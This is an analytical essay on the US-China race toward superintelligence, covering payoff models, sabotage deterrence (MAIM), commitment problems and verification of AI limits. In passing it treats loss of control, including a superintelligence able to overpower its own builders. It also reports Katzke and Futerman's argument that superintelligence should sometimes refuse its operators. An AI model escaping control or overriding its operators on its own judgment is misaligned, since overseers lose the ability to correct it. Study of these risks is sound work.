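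Someone who agrees with Lifland might still value a short buffer. If the model in *Racing to the Precipice* is expressed in months, each month of safety work removes an equal share of the risk. If complete safety takes five years, a six-month lead allows a tenth of the work and lowers the risk from 100% to 90%. The first few months might reduce the risk much more than that, because companies could fix their security and the faults they already know about, or much less, if alignment work helps only once it is finished. Amodei, who thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, seems to expect the early work to achieve a lot.

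Lifland instead wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have American developers continue as slowly as they could without losing, while trying to slow China down. This fallback is very close to the buffer Amodei described, but Lifland would rely on it only if negotiations failed.

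## Would a rival sit still while a decisive lead was being built?

China's government could respond to a growing American lead, though the estimates of how long a lead would last treat China's speed as fixed. The government would have most reason to respond before the lead became decisive, while it could still change the outcome. It might put more money and chips into its own AI, steal American models, sabotage American data centres, or start a war.

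### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, a country that arms only to protect itself makes its rivals feel less safe. They arm in response, which makes the first country feel less safe, so it arms further. This can happen even if no country wants a war. The problem is worse when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and with AI they often can't. For example, a country can use a model that finds software weaknesses to fix its own systems or to attack another country's.

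China has already retaliated against American export controls. By May 2025 it had banned exports of some critical minerals and rare earths. American supporters of the controls see them as a way to keep a dangerous technology from an authoritarian government, but Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, thinks they make conflict more likely. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Triolo warns that if Beijing thought American companies were using them to get close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have.

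Rendall and colleagues add that AI makes it hard to know who is stronger. Governments can count a rival's missiles and planes, but they can only guess what its AI would do in a war. Both countries might expect to win, and one might not know that the other had already broken into its military networks. A race would also encourage armed forces to let AI make decisions faster than people can. A country falling behind might even automate the launch of its nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

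Countries have sometimes gone to war because they feared a rival was about to become much stronger. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this would happen over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage might not work, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power for doing something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Leaders are also less likely to dismiss superintelligence when an American president tells them that whoever wins AI wins.

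### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to start one. They say a race makes sense only if superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and if governments understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. They don't defend either assumption, but ask what else would be true if both were.

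Building a decisive lead risks war between the great powers. To be decisive, superintelligence would have to increase a country's military power very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or intervene to stop it. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. China and Russia are safe from an American attack largely because they could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so an American project that seemed likely to take that ability away would threaten their survival. They might attack the project's data centres and chip factories before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small.

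Katzke and Futerman mention a war game in which the countries that fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, since the players faced no risk of a real nuclear strike. But people who reason this way in a war game might also do so in government.

The paper argues that the United States could race without a serious risk of war in only three cases. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing either, and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might hide its progress, but spies could watch the data centres, electricity use and staff that such a project needs. Or China might prefer to keep competing because it thought it had a good enough chance of winning.

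China has more reason to compete peacefully if it thinks it can win, which is a problem for proposals to win the race first and negotiate limits afterwards. China will only think it can win if the race is close, and a close race leaves no spare time for safety work. Today China is close enough that it can reasonably hope to catch up. The longer lead that Anthropic wants would give American developers more time for safety, but it would also give China less reason to keep competing peacefully.

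Better security creates a similar problem. If China can steal American models, it can keep up, and the lead is worth little. Preventing theft makes the lead more provocative, because it removes China's least violent way of staying in the race. There is still reason to protect the models, since terrorists could steal them too.

The second consequence concerns loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but argue that it would be more likely, and worse, if superintelligence were militarily decisive. An AI system that could defeat any country's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. The sudden progress that makes a lead decisive would also leave researchers very little time to adapt their control methods to each new system. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually has less reason to worry about this, but should also expect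 a smaller advantage from winning the race.

The third is damage to liberal democracy, since whoever commanded such a weapon would also have power over other Americans. Katzke and Futerman add that the speed and secrecy of a race would leave the public little say in how the system worked. Superintelligence would sometimes have to refuse its operators, as a soldier should refuse an illegal order.

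This is most damaging to Aschenbrenner's version of the proposal, in which a lead of a year or two gives the United States overwhelming force. Rendall and colleagues point out that he seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then intimidate China or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses.

The argument is weaker against someone who wants only a modest lead, to allow time for safety work. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, China has much less reason to attack, but the United States also has less to fear from coming second.

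### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that a race fits this description only if each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The numbers in the following table are invented. The first in each cell is the payoff to the United States and the second is the payoff to China.

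| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore its best reply in both cases. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

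Katzke and Futerman think the real situation is a trust dilemma. The next table differs from the first only in the payoff for racing alone, which falls from 4 to 2.

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China races, the United States still does best by racing. But if China holds back, the United States now gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing. The outcome is stable if both countries hold back or if both race, and which one happens depends on what each country expects the other to do.

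If the United States thinks there is a probability *p* that China will hold back, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better if *p* is above 50%. Katzke and Futerman's own table has the same structure but sets the payoff for mutual restraint at 10 instead of 3, which lowers the threshold to about 11%. Each country needs less trust in the other when the race is more dangerous, which is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

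They also give an example in which the United States has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence if it builds it, and believes there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad for the United States as a loss of control, a government that cares only about survival should go ahead, because the 10% risk from building is lower than the 20% risk from holding back. If inspectors could convince it that the chance of a secret Chinese project was only 5%, it should hold back.

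Whether racing alone is worth 2 or 4 depends partly on what governments want. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments mainly want to be safe. Amodei's "eternal 1991" is a more ambitious goal. An American government that wanted it badly enough might prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, even after allowing for the risks, and would then be in a prisoner's dilemma. If China thought the United States had this preference, it would have no reason to trust an American promise to hold back.

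The simple tables also leave out what countries earn from AI before anyone reaches AGI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon include these returns in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. The returns give even a government that fears AGI a reason to keep going. But Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding to the model risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, could create the conditions for cooperation.

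A trust dilemma is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma only if the two countries can check on each other. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often reveal other military secrets. Inspection is easier when the forbidden activity can be told apart from civilian work and takes place separately from it. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence projects to meet both conditions, because such projects would need enormous, purpose-built data centres.

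That argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. AI companies increasingly use their models to do research on the next ones, and customers use the same models to write software. An inspector could still count the chips in a data centre, but would find it harder to tell how many were being used to develop superintelligence.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a model to work out how bad a loss of control would have to be before a selfish government preferred a moratorium. Their model is based on the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, but it allows a disaster to be much worse than the worst possible defeat, which the earlier model ruled out.

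Two countries each choose to race or to pause. A safe victory is worth 1, and when the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. A disaster is worth −*C* to both countries. If *C* is 2, a disaster is twice as far below a safe defeat as a safe victory is above it. If a country races and wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses avoids this risk but loses some speed.

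Suppose the two countries are equally capable, and that a safe victory is worth 1, a loss 0 and a disaster −*C*. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe victory, so pausing is worth 0.5. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, but 15% of those victories end in disaster. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is less than 0.5 if *C* is above about 1.6.

When *C* is below 1.6, both countries race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, a mutual pause is stable, but the best reply to a rival that races is still to race, so the two countries are in a trust dilemma. Above about 8.9, each country would pause whatever the other did.

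A smaller prize makes a moratorium easier. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of 0, a moratorium becomes stable at about 0.8. Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty has almost the same effect, because cutting corners then does less to improve a country's chances. Claims that the winner will take everything, or that the route to superintelligence is already clear, make a race more likely if governments believe them.

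The most interesting result for the race-then-restrain position concerns the size of the lead. The table below applies the paper's formulas to three leads, on a scale where racing gives a country an advantage of 0.15 over a rival that pauses.

| Lead | *C* at which the leader joins a mutual pause | *C* at which the follower joins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 3.9 |

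A lead makes the leader more willing to pause, as supporters of the position say. But it makes the follower less willing, because the follower will probably lose if both countries pause, so it risks little by gambling. If *C* is 2, for example, two equal countries could agree to pause, but a country that was 0.3 behind would race even if the leader stopped. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

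A follower that races while the leader pauses may not be very dangerous, though. With a lead of 0.3, it wins only about 18% of the time, so the overall risk of disaster is about 3%, compared with 15% if two equal countries both raced. The model therefore gives some support to the idea of a safety buffer, although a lead also seems to make a voluntary moratorium harder to get.

The results depend on the generous assumptions that a pause removes all the risk and slows a country only a little. If making AI safe takes many years, as Lifland expects, a country would give up much more by pausing, and *C* would have to be higher. The results also assume that each country chooses only once and that both know how bad a disaster would be. In reality, each government has its own estimate, and both estimates would have to be high for a moratorium to happen.

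Roussel and colleagues think these estimates are rising. They point out that 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, and that 64% of Americans in a poll thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But most of their evidence comes from Western experts, voters and institutions, and we can learn little from it about what Chinese leaders believe. It also hasn't persuaded the Trump administration.

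### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In the model a follower can only race or pause, but it could also attack the leader's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would sabotage such a project before it was finished, because a country using superintelligence to bid for dominance would threaten them whether it succeeded or lost control. Since each country knows this, none should dare to try. The three call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

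A rival would start with covert interference, such as spoiling a training run. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make this less dangerous by discussing in advance which projects would provoke an attack, allowing some inspection, and building data centres far from cities.

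The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds rather than on retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. In response to critics, they argue that MAIM doesn't need to last as long as nuclear deterrence has, because it only has to prevent a bid for dominance for some years, until countries can verify each other's promises.

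Sabotage at the right moment requires knowing what a rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and attack for no reason, or it might miss a new method that needed few chips. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 surprised senior American officials, although the company had not been hiding. Each side might also strike first because it expected the other to misread its progress.

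Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this, but they think the problem comes from racing to superintelligence and that MAIM would reduce it. In their view, countries would spy on each other and consider sabotage anyway, so it is better if they talk about it first. This is a fair answer to the claim that MAIM is worse than an uncontrolled race, but it also counts against planning to race, because it means that racing itself brings the risk of a mistaken attack.

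It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear strike is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the red line. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that by then it could be too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, which would leave enough time.

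Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to allow inspections. MIRI also sees this as circular, because a country can't credibly threaten to respond to something it needs the inspections to see.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have suggested they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them by shutting down the American power grid. But the automation of research is gradual, so it would be harder to notice than a national blackout. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and it is hard to say when such a company's research becomes fully automated.

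Sabotage may not work well enough to deter anyone. A company can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy, and move its work if it loses a data centre. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. According to MIRI, the American and Chinese teams in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. A government that believed it was competing for control of the world would probably accept a delay. To deter it, a rival might have to threaten targets beyond the AI project, which would make a larger war more likely.

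Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage could be useful even if it only caused delays. A country under attack would have to spend money protecting its data centres instead of improving its AI, and it might switch to less threatening methods. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know what it intended.

Sabotage also risks escalation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide that it would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of threat to show that vague red lines can deter. If such a threat protects the American power grid, it may also protect American data centres, which would make China's threat of sabotage less credible.

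The threat of sabotage seems unlikely to reliably prevent a race, but sabotage could still matter. If the United States has a six-month lead and sabotage delays it by three months, it has lost half of its safety buffer. China could achieve much the same result by stealing a model, which a commenter defending MAIM described as arguably a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap. Other countries might be more desperate than China. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country like Russia, with weak AI of its own, might prefer war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

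### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues deny that a race is clearly under way. They write that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. China's public statements and actions do not clearly suggest that it is trying to get there first, and neither country has the secrecy and technology controls typical of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-associated actors "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a race. Much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies, which have an interest in lighter regulation and more government support.

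Triolo similarly calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. He says the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, have little or no connection to the military, and focus on civilian uses.

There is plenty of evidence that China wants to lead in AI. Its government published a national plan for AI in 2017, and Arnold writes that the country's top AI companies present their ambitions as part of a national strategy to lead the world by 2030. He adds that these companies have close ties to the government and must assist it whenever it asks, so their civilian status may mean little in a crisis. MIRI thinks China clearly intends to use science and technology to equal or surpass the United States in every area of international achievement.

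Some Chinese companies also talk about superintelligence. In the autumn of 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to work towards it, with more than $53 billion in investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, used this announcement to argue that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The plan is Alibaba's rather than the Chinese government's, but the company could hardly pursue it for long if Beijing objected.

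The two sides are partly talking about different things. A country can try to lead in AI by putting it into factories, hospitals and phones without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman make the same distinction for the United States, where the dominant view in 2024 was that the country should keep a general technological advantage. Most of the evidence about China shows this broader ambition, and Wu's announcement is the clearest exception.

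A government's public statements are also poor evidence of what it is doing, since it could be running a secret programme. China has stayed within a few months of American companies, which might mean that it is racing, or only that following is easier than leading.

The public evidence supports, at most, the claim that China wants to be a leading power in AI and has not visibly committed itself to reaching superintelligence first. This matters for American policy because the United States can provoke China into racing only if China isn't already doing so. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race will lead China to join one. Their evidence shows that the United States has been inconsistent too, since it allowed Nvidia to sell its capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

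### Can weakness invite conflict too?

Supporters of a race can answer that falling behind is also dangerous. In both payoff tables, the worst outcome for the United States is to hold back while China races. For example, the United States tries to deter an invasion of Taiwan partly by suggesting that it might intervene, and China might stop taking that seriously if it had much better military AI. An American government that let China get ahead to avoid provoking it could still end up in the war it had feared.

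Even if the United States held back, one side might still attack to stop the other from gaining a decisive lead. If China approached such a lead, the United States would have the same reasons to sabotage Chinese data centres that China now has to sabotage American ones.

Equality can be dangerous too. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the temptation to race is strongest when the two countries are nearly level. Governments that can't tell who is stronger may also both expect to win a war. Contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether the period of ambiguity before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself. One of them, Sarah Kreps, argues that faster development could make the situation more stable by making it clearer. A clear lead could have this effect if it convinced the weaker country that it would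 lose a war, but it could also prompt that country to fight while it still had a chance.

These are good reasons for the United States not to become weak, but they don't show that it needs a decisive lead. Strong defences and a nuclear arsenal that can survive a first strike could deter an attack without one. Frelinger and Mueller, for example, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends resilience, along with mutual restraint, instead of threats of preventive war.

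A government that wanted a decisive lead could try to protect that lead while building it. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would strengthen its data centres against attack, promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, and hide how far its AI had advanced. They admit this is risky, but they don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines, and it would keep an American victory possible. The strategy would also make the security dilemma worse, because China couldn't see how close the United States was to superintelligence and might misjudge it.

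China has less to fear from a proposal to use an American lead for six months of safety work than from one to isolate its government or dictate terms to it. But the data centres look the same in both cases, and a future president could change the plan. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia, and there is no reason to think China would be more trusting.

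The United States could make its intentions more believable by sharing methods for keeping AI under control, as Rendall and colleagues suggest. It did something similar when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing these methods would also benefit the United States, because no country gains when its rival loses control of superintelligence. But Chinese officials may still doubt American intentions, since they can also read the essay in which Amodei wants democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

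## Would a rival accept limits from a stronger opponent?

Even if the United States built a long lead without provoking sabotage or war, it would still need China's consent to turn that lead into mutual limits on AI. Anthropic thinks the chances of productive talks are best when the lead is large. A stronger country can offer and threaten more, but its rival also has more reason to worry about what the stronger country will do after the deal.

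### What a lead adds to an offer

A leader can offer things that an equal can't. China is short of advanced chips, so a deal could include access to American chips, American models and the medicines those models help to discover. China would then have something to lose if the deal broke down. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes a way to sell chips without giving up the lead in compute. The United States would aim for a fixed advantage instead of the largest possible one, and would export better chips as China's own chips improved.

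The Trump administration has already given away some of this leverage. In October 2025, Trump won a trade truce from China's president, Xi Jinping, without offering any chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Six weeks later he allowed the chip sales anyway, apparently for nothing in return.

Beijing may also value American chips less than the gap in compute suggests. The Chinese government had signalled that it would make customers keep using Huawei's products and let foreign chips fill the gaps. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips at first, but in November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips. If he is right, Beijing is accepting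 a large disadvantage to avoid depending on the United States, and it may not want a deal that makes it more dependent.

A leader can also threaten to withhold chips, but this only works if the threat is conditional. If China expects the controls to stay whatever it does, it gains nothing by agreeing to limits. China can make threats too. When it restricted exports of rare earths in 2025, Washington had to delay a major expansion of its export controls, as The Wire China (2025) reported. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) adds that the administration held back from punishing Chinese cyberespionage with new controls or sanctions for fear of upsetting the truce. The United States was ahead in AI throughout this period, but that did not give it the stronger position in every negotiation.

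A country with a large lead can also tolerate small violations. Suppose the United States and its rival agree to stop where they are, and inspectors would take three months to notice a secret project the rival was running at full speed. If the United States started 12 months ahead, it would still be nine months ahead when it found out, but if it started only two months ahead, it would be a month behind. A stronger country can therefore accept an agreement with weaker inspections.

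A large American lead makes limits easier for the United States to accept but harder for China. If the United States cheated for three months, a 12-month lead would grow to 15 months, which might be enough to make the lead decisive.

### The commitment problem

War is destructive, so there should almost always be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that each side has secrets about its strength and reasons to lie about them. Another is the commitment problem, which arises because no higher authority can hold the stronger government to its promises.

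The same thing can happen to a deal on AI. In this example with invented numbers, AI will bring the United States and China combined benefits worth 100 a year for ten years. If both keep racing, they waste 20 of this each year, leaving 45 for the United States and 35 for China. A deal to limit AI would avoid the waste and give the United States 55 and China 45, so both prefer it to racing.

But suppose the deal stops China from catching up while the United States keeps its other advantages. After a year, China is so far behind that it could get only 10 a year by racing again. The United States can then reopen the deal and offer 11, and China will have to accept.

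| Outcome | China's ten-year total | US ten-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep racing | 350 | 450 |
| Both keep the deal | 450 | 550 |
| US reopens the deal after a year | 144 | 856 |

If China expects the United States to reopen the deal, China will refuse the deal, and each country will end up 100 worse off than if both had kept to it. The United States can't solve this by being generous at the start. Even if it gave China the whole 100 in the first year, China's total would be only 199, still much less than it could get by racing.

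The problem doesn't require anyone in this example to be greedy or dishonest, and Fearon emphasises that it arises even when each government understands the other's motives perfectly. The weaker side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whether or not it also fears an attack. Chinese leaders could believe that Amodei sincerely wants to share the benefits of AI and still refuse, because a future American president would decide whether to share them.

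Fearon's own model is about preventive war. Let the rising country's chance of winning a war be *p*₁ now and *p*₂ later, and let *c* be what a war would cost the declining country. Everything in dispute is worth 1 per period, and δ, between 0 and 1, is how much both sides value the next period compared with this one. The declining country attacks if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

If the rising country's chance of winning is going to increase from 50% to 80%, and δ is 0.9, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is *c*/100. The declining country would therefore attack even if its losses from the war equaled the value of everything in dispute for a whole period. Both countries would have done better with a permanent equal split.

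In this model, war is more likely when the expected shift in power is larger, and advocates of the race-then-restrain position want a very large shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that the risk of war is significant.

A deal on AI most resembles another of Fearon's cases, in which what one side gives up is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they didn't trust him not to use the islands to press for more, and the two sides fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. China would be in a similar position to Finland's if it agreed to slow its AI development, since it would have less power to resist the next demand. Powell (2006) shows that this case and preventive war depend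 on the same basic mechanism.

### When the weaker side would accept

The commitment problem disappears if China can't prevent the shift in power. Suppose the United States will pull ahead whatever China does, so that racing is worth only 10 a year to China after the first year. Racing then gives China 125 in total (35 in the first year plus nine years at 10). A deal is worth 144 even if the United States reopens it, so China should take it.

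This supports Aschenbrenner's plan to wait until an American victory is clear before making an offer. But China would accept because it had no alternative, and it could not make the United States keep its side of the bargain. The United States would set the terms, and any limits on its own AI would last only as long as it wanted them. A mutual deal is hardest to reach before victory is clear, while the American lead is growing and China can still resist, and a plan to race first has to go through this period.

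A deal can also survive if it barely changes the balance of power. If what China could get by racing fell only from 35 to 33 after a year of limits, the United States could not push it below 34. China's total would then be 351, just enough to make the deal worthwhile. Fearon similarly argues that if two countries can hand over territory in small enough pieces, neither has to make a concession that suddenly leaves it at the other's mercy. Governments might limit AI in stages too, perhaps starting with a short pause and extending it once both had complied. This would be much harder if a few weeks of recursive self-improvement could produce a decisive lead.

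The leader could also give up some of its strength. In nineteenth-century Europe, countries that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, and Fearon interprets this as a way to avoid preventive war. An American government could similarly sell China more chips or limit the compute that American companies use for research. That would make its promises more believable, but it would use up the lead that was supposed to produce the deal.

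### Trading throttling for pacing

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib want the United States to use its strength differently. In an earlier essay for Lawfare, they argued that a race for AI supremacy is misguided. The winner might gain unassailable military dominance, but the country that came second could be annihilated if war broke out. This gives China a good reason to reject second place however much it gets in return, since benefits such as cheap medicines would do little to make up for being defenceless.

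Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, conclude that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States must therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling", which means holding back China's AI development, to get a mutual deal. The obvious way to throttle China would be to restrict its access to compute. Under the deal, the United States would give up throttling in exchange for China's agreement to pacing.

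The threat makes refusal less attractive. In the earlier example, China preferred racing because it was worth 35 a year. If throttling reduced that to 12, ten years of racing would be worth only 120, and China would do better even with a deal that the United States later reopened. But China would be accepting a bad deal under pressure, and would have a strong reason to leave it once it could make enough chips of its own. This is presumably why Goldstein and Salib combine the threat with an offer that China would find tolerable.

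Whether China stays in second place depends on what the two countries limit. Suppose China is six months behind and both agree to develop AI at half speed. China will still be behind by the same amount of progress, and it will now need a year to cover it. If they instead agree to stop at the same level of capability, the United States will reach that level first and then lose its whole lead as China catches up.

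Goldstein and Salib's proposal therefore differs from Anthropic's hope of staying far ahead while winning China's cooperation. If they are right, the United States must choose between keeping its lead and getting limits, because it can't have both for long. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI might gladly give up the lead for limits, but someone who thinks that peace depends on democratic superiority could not accept that trade.

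The threat has its own weaknesses. The United States already restricts China's access to chips, so it would have to threaten something worse or promise to lift restrictions that many American politicians regard as permanent. Throttling also takes time to work, and a threat made today may persuade China to build its own supply chain faster. The United States would probably have to make the offer fairly soon, well before the victory that Aschenbrenner wants to wait for.

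### What China says it wants

Chinese leaders say they want international rules for AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). When he visited the White House in September, he asked for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

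But when the heads of leading American companies called for a slowdown that same month, China's foreign ministry dismissed the call as "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer says he thinks the reaction partly reflects fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economic development. He doesn't expect the reaction to be permanent, because Chinese companies may find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

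If Singer is right, a long American lead could delay an agreement. Companies that are two years behind will usually see dangerous behaviour two years later. The United States could show them its own evidence sooner, but that would help only if they trusted it.

The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, published a similarly cautious assessment a day earlier. *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose full title adds "Don't count them out either", notes that worries about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' meeting. Carnegie's experts put more of the responsibility on Washington. Leicht says the American government would first have to agree that pacing is desirable, and that Trump had indicated he wasn't interested.

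The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* is more pessimistic about Beijing. It agrees that the Chinese government has long wanted a dialogue on AI safety, but considers that government unlikely to be willing to make robust commitments and keep them. That may be true, although the same doubt could apply to an American government that changes its chip policy every few months.

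Chinese commentators link safety talks to export controls. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, has warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Asia Times (2026) found that state media and commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls further and generally agreed that this would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

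These statements do not make ending the controls a formal precondition. China has kept talking with the controls in force, and Xinhua, the state news agency, did not mention chips in its account of Xi's talks with Trump in November. It seems more likely that the controls make Beijing suspicious of any American proposal for limits. Ending them could still become a condition for a binding deal, since China would be reluctant to promise to slow down while the United States was also slowing it down.

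The same commentators thought Trump wanted talks because he was afraid China was gaining an advantage. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 mostly poorer countries. A lead gives the United States little bargaining power if China doesn't believe the lead exists. According to Fearon, Russia refused to compromise with Japan before the war of 1904 because it was sure it was much stronger. Japan knew this was wrong but couldn't prove it without revealing how it planned to win. American companies may have similar difficulty proving their lead if it depends on secret models and methods.

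Some Chinese scholars are more hopeful. After Trump visited Beijing in May, a research centre at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising", even though it saw strategic competition intensifying. It credited the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two governments.

Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a less hopeful conversation in Beijing, involving an American who had met Communist Party advisers and heads of Chinese AI labs. Told that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken over a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination, the Chinese participant replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Agreements on nuclear weapons didn't cause the Soviet collapse, but the remark shows how a weaker country might see a bargain with a stronger one.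 Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" would not change this view.

### What each side would have to check

Before inspectors could check anything, the two countries would have to define what they were limiting. The possibilities Leicht mentions include the capabilities of new models, how companies divide their compute, and the balance between serving customers and developing new systems. He notes that even American companies had not agreed on a standard.

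The United States would want to know how many advanced chips China had, including smuggled ones and those made by Huawei, and whether anyone was using them for a secret project. China would have to look inside American companies, whose best models may be unreleased. It would also worry about ordinary data centres, because American companies, with nine times as much compute, could gain a great deal by quietly moving chips from serving customers to research.

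AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide by examining companies' digital records, working alongside their staff, questioning them, and inspecting the hardware. That seems plausible for a run in a large data centre the inspectors already know about, but less so for an undeclared site, or for a small team that discovers a more efficient way to train models.

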